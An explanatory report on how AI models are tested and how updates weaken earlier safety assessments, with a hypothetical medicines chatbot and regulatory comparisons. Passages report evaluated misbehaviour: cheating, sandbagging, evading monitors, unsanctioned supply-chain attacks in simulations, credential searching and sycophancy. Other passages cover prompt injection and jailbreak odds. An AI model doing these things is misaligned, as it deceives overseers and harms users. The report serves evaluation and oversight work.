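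OpenAI gets closer to real use by replaying past work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new last turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then graded each result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Astra got 34 flags at level 3, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model got a flag at level 4, which indicates a broader misaligned plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of level 4 flags. That limit applies, at best, to use by OpenAI's own engineers, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as a signal about internal risk.

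The limit also depends on what share of failures the monitor catches. If that share is d, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d), so if the monitor missed half, the limit would be about 1 in 9,000. Nobody knows d for level 4, because the only level-4 flags so far have been false alarms or responses to synthetic tests of the monitor. The monitor relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's.

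Human graders miss failures too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) ran a cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first thought the flagged cases were grading errors. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and the automatic grader had been right.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption about real use. Suppose 1 in 10,000 random phrasings gets the chatbot to explain a lethal dose. Ordinary members may never come across one. A program that tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a person who adapts each attempt to the last answer should do better than the program. Whoever finds a phrasing that works can post it online, and it may work nearly every time others try it.

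Test results for attacks depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers given 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. The two tests also differ in other ways, but a buyer who saw only the 99.79% would think Astra much more resistant than one who saw only Gray Swan's result. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. A claim about attackers should therefore specify their skill, access, time and number of tries. For example, the insurer would learn more from "Six specialists with 40 hours each failed to get a lethal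 dose out of version 31" than from a failure rate.

### Abilities that a test does not draw out

A test can also understate what an unchanged model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI still described its findings as showing only the models' minimum capabilities.

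A success proves that the model has the ability, but failures prove much less. Had GPT-6.2 Astra failed all 12 times, the formula would have ruled out only success rates above 22%, and only for the tools, instructions and running time that AISI gave it. A later user with better tools might still have got in. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should therefore list everything the testers tried and say whether they trained the model further on the task.

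Safeguards make such tests harder to interpret. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the models with safeguards on, as in public deployment. Switching them off was the right choice for measuring ability, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. On some tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate of ability.

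Models may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model did so and evaded monitors built to detect sandbagging. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so without instructions.

Results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. He may be right, but the evaluators used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement.

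### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's pedestrian detector, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

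Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reported reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. Because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra expressed awareness so often, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

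Counting these remarks doesn't show whether awareness changes behaviour. Peralice tested that directly by adding one sentence to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, and the comparison comes from a single artificial environment. But only the sentence changed, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of remarks.

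More trials don't solve this problem, because if all 30,000 test conversations contain the same clue that they are a test, the assessor only learns how the model behaves when it sees the clue. OpenAI's replayed tasks should contain fewer clues, yet Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than its predecessor. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but OpenAI could only leave out tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

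Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model worked on hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. In some runs, it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into software outside the exercise. This kind of behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of real danger. AISI doesn't yet know whether it does, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

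### What only running the model can reveal

Despite these limits, testing shows directly what a particular model does, which no inspection of a company's procedures can do. OpenAI built a test in which a model stuck on a very hard hacking problem could cheat by attacking a neighbouring server. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than Sol. The two tests give models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results can be right. An auditor who sampled OpenAI's release decisions could have checked that the company had run its tests, but could not have predicted how often either model would attack.

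Tests can also show which failures have increased even when the total has fallen. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra was flagged less often overall than its predecessor but more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A company that gives the model access to its servers can respond by moving its keys somewhere safer.

The insurer can use version 31's results in the same way as long as that version stays in service. It should ask to see the four dangerous conversations as well as the count. If all four are about combining painkillers with blood thinners, the insurer can have the app send those questions to a pharmacist.

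## How changes after release undo earlier test results

When version 32 of the medicines chatbot goes live on 10 August, the insurer's report on version 31 will describe a product that its members can no longer use. The scope statement covers this case, because the report's conclusion lapses when any listed item changes. But the chatbot can also become less safe when none of those items change.

| What changes | How it could affect the medicines chatbot | Would matching file hashes rule it out? |
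|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on recent conversations | Yes, if the servers really run the file |
| System configuration | Somebody adds an instruction to keep answers short, and the model drops its warnings | Only for settings with a recorded hash |
| Serving infrastructure | A software fault makes the servers pick the wrong words | No |
| Users and attackers | Members start asking about a new weight-loss drug, or somebody posts a prompt that gets past the filter | No |
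| The world | A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a common painkiller | No |

### New weights

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented case of new weights making a model worse. The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or telling users what they want to hear.

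The review before launch had four main parts:

- Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.
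- A small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers, and it gave the results more weight.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again.

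When a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication, it replied, "I am so proud of you," according to a CNN report quoted in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an analysis by the civil-society group The Future Society. That reply would have given an insurer good reason to worry, and a medicines test that only asked about doses might not have caught the problem.

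Much narrower training can also have broad effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further) to write insecure code. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose.

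The size of the effect varies between models. When another researcher, Dickson, fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, they gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Even at the higher rate, a test of 200 independent questions would produce no misaligned answers about a quarter of the time. Kaplan also cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

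*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but by June GPT-4 had largely stopped providing it, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about four.

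The paper's first version had tested only primes, so the right answer was always yes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could really test for primes, and only GPT-4's way of guessing had changed. They argued that the paper had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of a loss of capability.

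The revised paper includes composites and still reports the large drop. Chen and colleagues picked their composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed on the hard ones, which would explain why the two teams' results differ.

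The distinction between behaviour and capability matters little to the insurer, because its members are affected by what the chatbot tells them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model. The distinction matters more for a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expected abilities to stay largely the same between releases, because models acquire them in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat. That expectation now looks dated, since The Future Society found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. Better training may only have drawn out abilities the models already had, but an assessor who had failed to draw them out before the update would still need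 to test again.

### Changed settings and faulty servers

Outsiders often can't tell whether new weights or something else caused a change in behavior. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested a model through gpt-5-chat-latest, an API name that OpenAI offered for evaluating the model behind ChatGPT. An AI model played a user who was sinking into delusions or conspiracy theories, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and another model graded the replies. The researchers compared their early October 2025 results with mid-August results for the same scenarios.

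In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. By October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. The test used only fourteen scenarios, and the August run came from an earlier benchmarking project. However, GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Because the service had improved, a damning report from August would have been unfair to it in October.

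Sometimes the company publishes the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that ran its Claude models that August and September. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted.

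The fault affected some users much more than others because, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. On Google Cloud, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an assessor who sent 1,000 questions there would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Another of the faults came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had put in a workaround because the system sometimes dropped the most probable next token. They removed it in August 2025, believing that they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. (The remaining fault produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters.)

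Changing a product's settings can affect its performance as much as changing the servers it runs on. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium in March 2026 to shorten users' waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The API was unaffected, so a test through it would have missed the decline.

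An experiment by Kaplan suggests that reasoning settings can affect safety as well as quality. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then asked them unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept being stopped by their operator. Llama 3.1 8B gave worse answers as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, did no worse than a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning, the same Qwen weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

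A developer could fine-tune a model, test it with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and then trigger the problem months later by turning reasoning off to save money. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in two small models, and nobody knows how often ordinary updates cause it. But the result is a good reason to include the reasoning setting in a scope statement and to test with reasoning both on and off.

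### Users, attackers and the world

A test result is an average over a mix of questions, and the mix can change. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 questions about drug interactions and to 1 in 100,000 of all other questions. If drug-interaction questions make up 1% of the total, the overall rate is about 1 in 50,000, well below the insurer's limit of 1 in 10,000. If a new drug becomes popular and their share rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 9,200, which exceeds the limit.

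OpenAI reports in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Attackers can change the mix of prompts a model receives more quickly than ordinary users can, by sharing a prompt that works.

A model can also fail because the world around it changes. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from before chatbots. The grocery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. The property company Zillow relied on a model that nobody had adjusted to a changing housing market. Zillow overpaid for houses, lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021.

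The correct answers to questions put to the medicines chatbot can change after release. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose, the old answer becomes dangerous, and the answer key for the 1,000 test conversations is out of date. Web search might help the chatbot keep up, but its answers would then also depend on pages that anybody can edit.

### Interviews on "AI impermanence"

Brecker and colleagues use "impermanence" to mean any change in an AI system's behaviour over time. Between August and November 2022, they conducted 25 interviews with 26 experts: 14 technical specialists from industry, 8 academic researchers and 4 assessors. They sorted the changes by intention. A system can change by accident (because of a hidden flaw in the data or a change in the world), through updates, or by design, when it keeps learning during use.

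They drew eight implications for assessment. The first three concern the examination, the next three concern its conclusion, and the last two concern how long that conclusion stays valid.

1. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, because they can't foresee what a batch of new training data will do.
2. They can test for outside causes only to a limited extent, since data about the future doesn't exist yet.
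3. Nobody can fully explain what a complex model has learned, which makes it hard to find out what has changed.
4. Rare cases may surface only after the assessment. One system used people's steps to detect illnesses. When its results for one person looked odd, the developers suspected a faulty device, but the person had a rare illness that affected how they moved.
5. Human bias can return through new data, or through variables that stand in for the ones developers removed.
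6. A conclusion reached in one region or organisation may not hold in another.
7. A conclusion can expire because users or the world have changed, even if the system hasn't.
8. Some systems are meant to learn during use, so a rule that calls for reassessment after every substantial change would call for it constantly.

European data-protection certificates can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system doesn't change substantially. Brecker and colleagues argue that assessors should set the period for each AI system according to how quickly its surroundings change, rather than use a fixed one.

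The study explains how conclusions become outdated better than it shows how often this happens. It relies on the opinions of experts, most of whom were in Europe and only four of whom were assessors. The interviews ended in the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Interviewees said organisations typically avoided retraining their systems for fear of unwanted changes, but companies that sell chatbots and coding assistants now retrain theirs regularly.

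### How often models change

The Future Society analysed 143 updates in the changelogs of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025, or roughly one update per company every two and a half weeks. It judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the group counted new features and wider availability as possible sources of risk, such as a web search tool for Mistral's chatbot and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Many of the updates therefore did not change the models' weights. But changelogs omit changes that companies don't announce. OpenAI did not proactively announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

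Some products change much faster. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next round of training. Cursor wants the data to come from the model it is training, so it has to keep releasing new checkpoints to users.

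By March 2026 Cursor was updating Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, in much the same way. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it can do this as often as every five hours.

The insurer's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials for each version. The yearly total depends on how often the developer releases a new one:

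| New version | Versions a year | Trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 4 | 120,000 |
| Every week | 52 | 1.56 million |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 52.6 million |

When new Composer checkpoints are released at their fastest pace, a tester would have to complete 100 trials a minute, day and night, and would finish the report on each checkpoint just as the next checkpoint replaced it.

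### Small updates and cheap tests

A developer might reply that most updates change very little and that computers can run the tests overnight. The second point is largely right. If one trial and its automatic grading cost two cents (an assumed price), 1.56 million trials would cost about $31,000 a year. But if two pharmacists each spent a minute grading every answer, each weekly version would take 1,000 hours, the full-time work of 25 pharmacists.

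Even a developer that can afford this testing will get false alarms. Suppose a version's true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the insurer requires. It still has a 26% chance of giving at least one dangerous answer in 30,000 trials, so a developer whose versions were all this good would fail the test in about 13 weeks of the year and would soon be tempted to rerun it until it passed. Allowing up to two failures in 63,000 trials gives the same confidence and passes such a version about 97% of the time, but doubles the yearly total to 3.3 million trials.

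Regression tests take fewer resources. They compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions to find anything that has got worse. A hard set of questions therefore doesn't make the new version look worse, and a grader's mistakes largely cancel out if it makes the same ones each time. Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points with sets of up to 180 questions. This works well for common failures, but a rise in dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is a shift of only 0.09 percentage points, far too small for a test of that size to detect.

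The choice of test questions matters even more than their number. GPT-4o's test results looked good because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Kaplan's overall score did not show the effects of harmful training. He found them only when he looked at particular kinds of behaviour.

In April 2026, Anthropic had a suitable test but ran it too late. It had added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, so the company released the change. Only after users complained about the tool did Anthropic run a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction after four days and now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt.

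A test can also miss a fault by running under the wrong conditions. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, and Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. But the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

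Slow drift is also hard to detect because each change can be too small to cause alarm. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins more often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the word became 175% more common after that model's launch. A reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, no sudden drop in a test result pointed to the cause. Goblins are harmless, but a dangerous habit could grow in the same way. If it became 2% more common with each weekly version, no comparison with the previous week would look alarming, yet it would be 2.8 times as common after a year. A developer can guard against this by also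 comparing each version with a much older one.

The claim that most updates are small is therefore hard to rely on as a safeguard. Most updates may require little engineering, but a single instruction about length reduced the quality of Claude Code's work. One of the lessons OpenAI listed from its GPT-4o update was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Monitoring after release catches some problems that tests miss. Cursor's model Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model trained on live use can't cheat successfully for long, because cheating that raises a benchmark score is less likely to satisfy real users.

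That point is fair for programmers, who can usually see whether their code runs, but much weaker for the medicines chatbot. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before launch liked it, and thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make it sycophantic. A member who gets a friendly, confident and wrong answer about a dose may well give it a thumbs-up too.

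## Deciding whether an update needs a new assessment

When version 32 replaces version 31, the insurer and its assessor have to decide whether to keep the old conclusion, retest the parts that the update may have affected, or reassess everything.

Keeping the old conclusion makes sense if the update changes nothing the conclusion depends on, such as when the developer only changes the app's colours. A partial retest saves money, but the assessor needs a reason to think that the untested parts still behave as before. Only a full reassessment requires no assumption about what the update did.

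In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues argue for more partial retesting, with the amount of work depending on the size of the change. They observe that even small changes to training data can affect a model unpredictably, so under current practice a team that retrains a model would repeat the whole York method and write a new safety case. Partial retesting would save a lot of effort, but this unpredictability makes it hard to do safely.

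### Conditions that somebody can check

The scope statement for version 31 said that the conclusion would lapse as soon as the developer changed any listed item. A less careful assessor might have written that the conclusion "remains valid unless the chatbot changes significantly", which would probably have left the developer to decide what "significantly" meant.

A useful validity condition has a yes-or-no answer and names the person who checks it. The insurer could use these (the details are invented):

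- The weights, system prompt and filter settings still have their recorded hashes. The developer's release software compares them before each release.
- Questions about drug interactions make up less than 5% of the total. The developer counts them every week. (With the failure rates used earlier, the chatbot would exceed the insurer's limit of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 when the share reached about 9%.)
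- No regulator has changed the maximum dose of a medicine in the test. The insurer's pharmacists check on the first of each month.

An expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to list, and it still works if people forget to check the conditions. But a date alone is a poor safeguard for a product that changes quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates for high-risk systems can last four or five years, depending on the type. A chatbot updated weekly would go through 208 versions in four years.

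Brundage and colleagues recommend certificates that list their conditions and automatically lose their status when a material change occurs, pending a review. The downgrade means that the old evidence may no longer apply to the product, though the product may still be safe. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand what to do during the review. It could send all medicines questions to a pharmacist or accept the risk for a week, for example.

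### How doubt accumulates

Each update may seem too minor to justify a full reassessment, yet the old conclusion becomes less reliable with every one. The assessor can put an upper limit on the total doubt with two numbers:

- a is the most probability that the assessor gives to the old version having exceeded the failure limit.
- d is the most probability that the assessor gives to any one update making things worse, meaning that it raises the failure rate.

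Suppose that the developer has released k updates since the full assessment. The current version can exceed the limit only if the old version already did or at least one update made things worse. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(current version exceeds the limit) ≤ a + kd

| Updates since the full assessment | Upper limit on doubt if a = 5% and d = 1% | Upper limit on doubt if a = 5% and d = 0.1% |
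|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 52 | 57% | 10.2% |
| 95 | 100% | 14.5% |

The 57% means that after a year, the old assessment can guarantee no more than 43% confidence in the current version. After 95 updates at d = 1%, it can guarantee none. This loss of guaranteed confidence doesn't mean that the chatbot is probably unsafe, because some updates improve it and others make it slightly worse but leave it within the limit.

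The formula holds whether or not the updates are related. If the assessor knew the risks were independent, the figure for 52 updates would fall from 57% to 44%. But the same people usually make and test all the updates, so assuming independence is hard to justify.

Both a and d are degrees of belief, and the assessor can't read them directly from a test report. Version 31 gave 4 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations. An insurer that considered every failure rate equally likely before the test should now put the probability that the true rate exceeds 5 in 1,000 at about 44%. With only one dangerous answer, that probability would be about 4%.

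Evidence for d is even harder to find. By the formula for clean trials, an assessor would need to see about 300 updates in a row that made nothing worse to support a d of 1% with 95% confidence. At one update a week, that would take almost six years, and the assessor would have to fully test every version and assume that future updates resembled past ones. In practice, d is mostly a judgement about the developer's care and the type of update.

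Researchers in software reliability have worked on similar problems for decades, particularly for safety systems in nuclear plants. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the few beliefs an assessor can defend, such as "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is below this limit". They then calculate the worst case consistent with those beliefs. The formula above is a simple example of this approach.

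In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that an assessor can be too optimistic about a new version even when it is certainly better than the old one. The assessor makes this mistake by applying all their beliefs about the old version's failure rate to the new version, then revising those beliefs using the new version's test results.

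An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the old version fails once in 100 uses and a 90% chance that it fails once in 100,000. If the old version has the higher failure rate, the update is certain to reduce it, but only to once in 1,000 uses. The new version then passes 3,000 trials without a failure. An assessor who reused the old beliefs would almost completely rule out a bad version, because software that fails once in 100 uses would almost never pass that many trials. But the update would have made the fault rarer and therefore harder to find, and software that fails once in 1,000 uses passes 3,000 trials about 5% of the time. The probability that the new version fails that often is about 0.6%, which is small but far higher than the assessor thinks.

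In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) worked out when a period of limited use without accidents can justify wider use of self-driving cars. A chatbot developer can do something similar by releasing a version to 1% of users first. However, a developer that releases a new version every Monday can rely on only a week's record for each one, unless it has separate grounds for believing that the new version is no worse than the last.

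### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices can go on sale. A maker normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has also let makers ask for permission for future changes when they apply for the device itself. The current advice for AI products is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the previous edition, FDA set out the procedure in detail:

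1. The maker writes a plan with three parts. One describes the planned changes, another gives the method for making and testing them, including the pass marks, and the last assesses their benefits and risks.
2. FDA reviews the device together with every change in the plan. If FDA authorises the plan, it becomes part of the authorised device.
3. Before each update, the maker checks whether the plan describes the change and whether staff have followed the agreed method.
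4. If both answers are yes, the maker records the change and releases it without a new application. If either answer is no, the usual rules apply, and a significant change will probably need new permission.

A maker can therefore break the plan even when making a change the plan lists. If a retrained model misses its pass mark and the maker releases it anyway, FDA can seize the device or go to court. The maker may decide not to make a planned change.

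FDA limits what a plan can contain. In 2024, it published draft advice on change control plans for all kinds of devices. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that FDA wanted "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker could test, not a list of everything the maker might ever change. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, major changes to a device's intended use, such as extending it to a new group of patients, generally don't belong in a plan. A chatbot authorised for adults, for example, couldn't start advising on children's doses under a plan.

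Another rule stops makers from lowering the standard through a series of small updates and then using the latest version as the baseline for their next product. Makers of many devices get permission by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change control plan, FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes under the plan.

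The plans also depend on the maker's processes. In the approval route for the riskiest devices, FDA must reject a plan if the maker's production methods and controls don't meet the agency's quality rules.

This arrangement suits a device that does one job with a measurable result, such as finding tumours on scans, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper notes that such a device can change through its model, prompts, search methods, guardrails or user interface. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

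Makers may also need to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which they build the device (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). This matters because a maker that rents its model from another company can't plan that company's changes to it. These ideas are only a basis for discussion, and FDA hasn't yet adopted any of them.

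### Cars: approving the maker's update process

Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, a national authority approves how a carmaker handles vehicle software updates in general, whereas the FDA authorises particular future changes.

The carmaker first shows the authority its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the carmaker still follows the procedures.

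For each update, the carmaker then has to identify which vehicles and systems it affects. It must record whether the update changes anything the authority relied on when it approved the vehicle type, or adds a function the vehicle didn't have at that time. The carmaker can usually release an update to the music player without further permission. If an update to the braking software affects the type approval, the carmaker must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. An identification number for the approved software shows which version a car should have.

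The authority has therefore approved the carmaker's method for sorting updates, and it sees only those the carmaker puts in the second group. A carmaker that wrongly classified a braking update as harmless could release it without review. The authority could then discover the mistake only in the records or after an accident.

Carmakers can also keep the braking software separate from the music player and show that an update to one doesn't affect the other. Chatbot developers can't do this, because a chatbot uses the same weights to discuss medicines and write poems. Training it to write better poems could change its medical advice.

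### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

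The Act treats planned changes more leniently. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications as long as the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles FDA's change control plans, except that providers of many kinds of high-risk system carry out the assessment themselves, so no outsider approves the planned changes beforehand.

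The test for unplanned changes is also somewhat circular. A provider has to reassess the system if a change has affected its compliance, but it may need to do the reassessment to find out. OpenAI would have had this difficulty with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

General-purpose models come under different rules. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when another company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rough guide, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure can instead use a third of the threshold at which the rules for that type of model apply.

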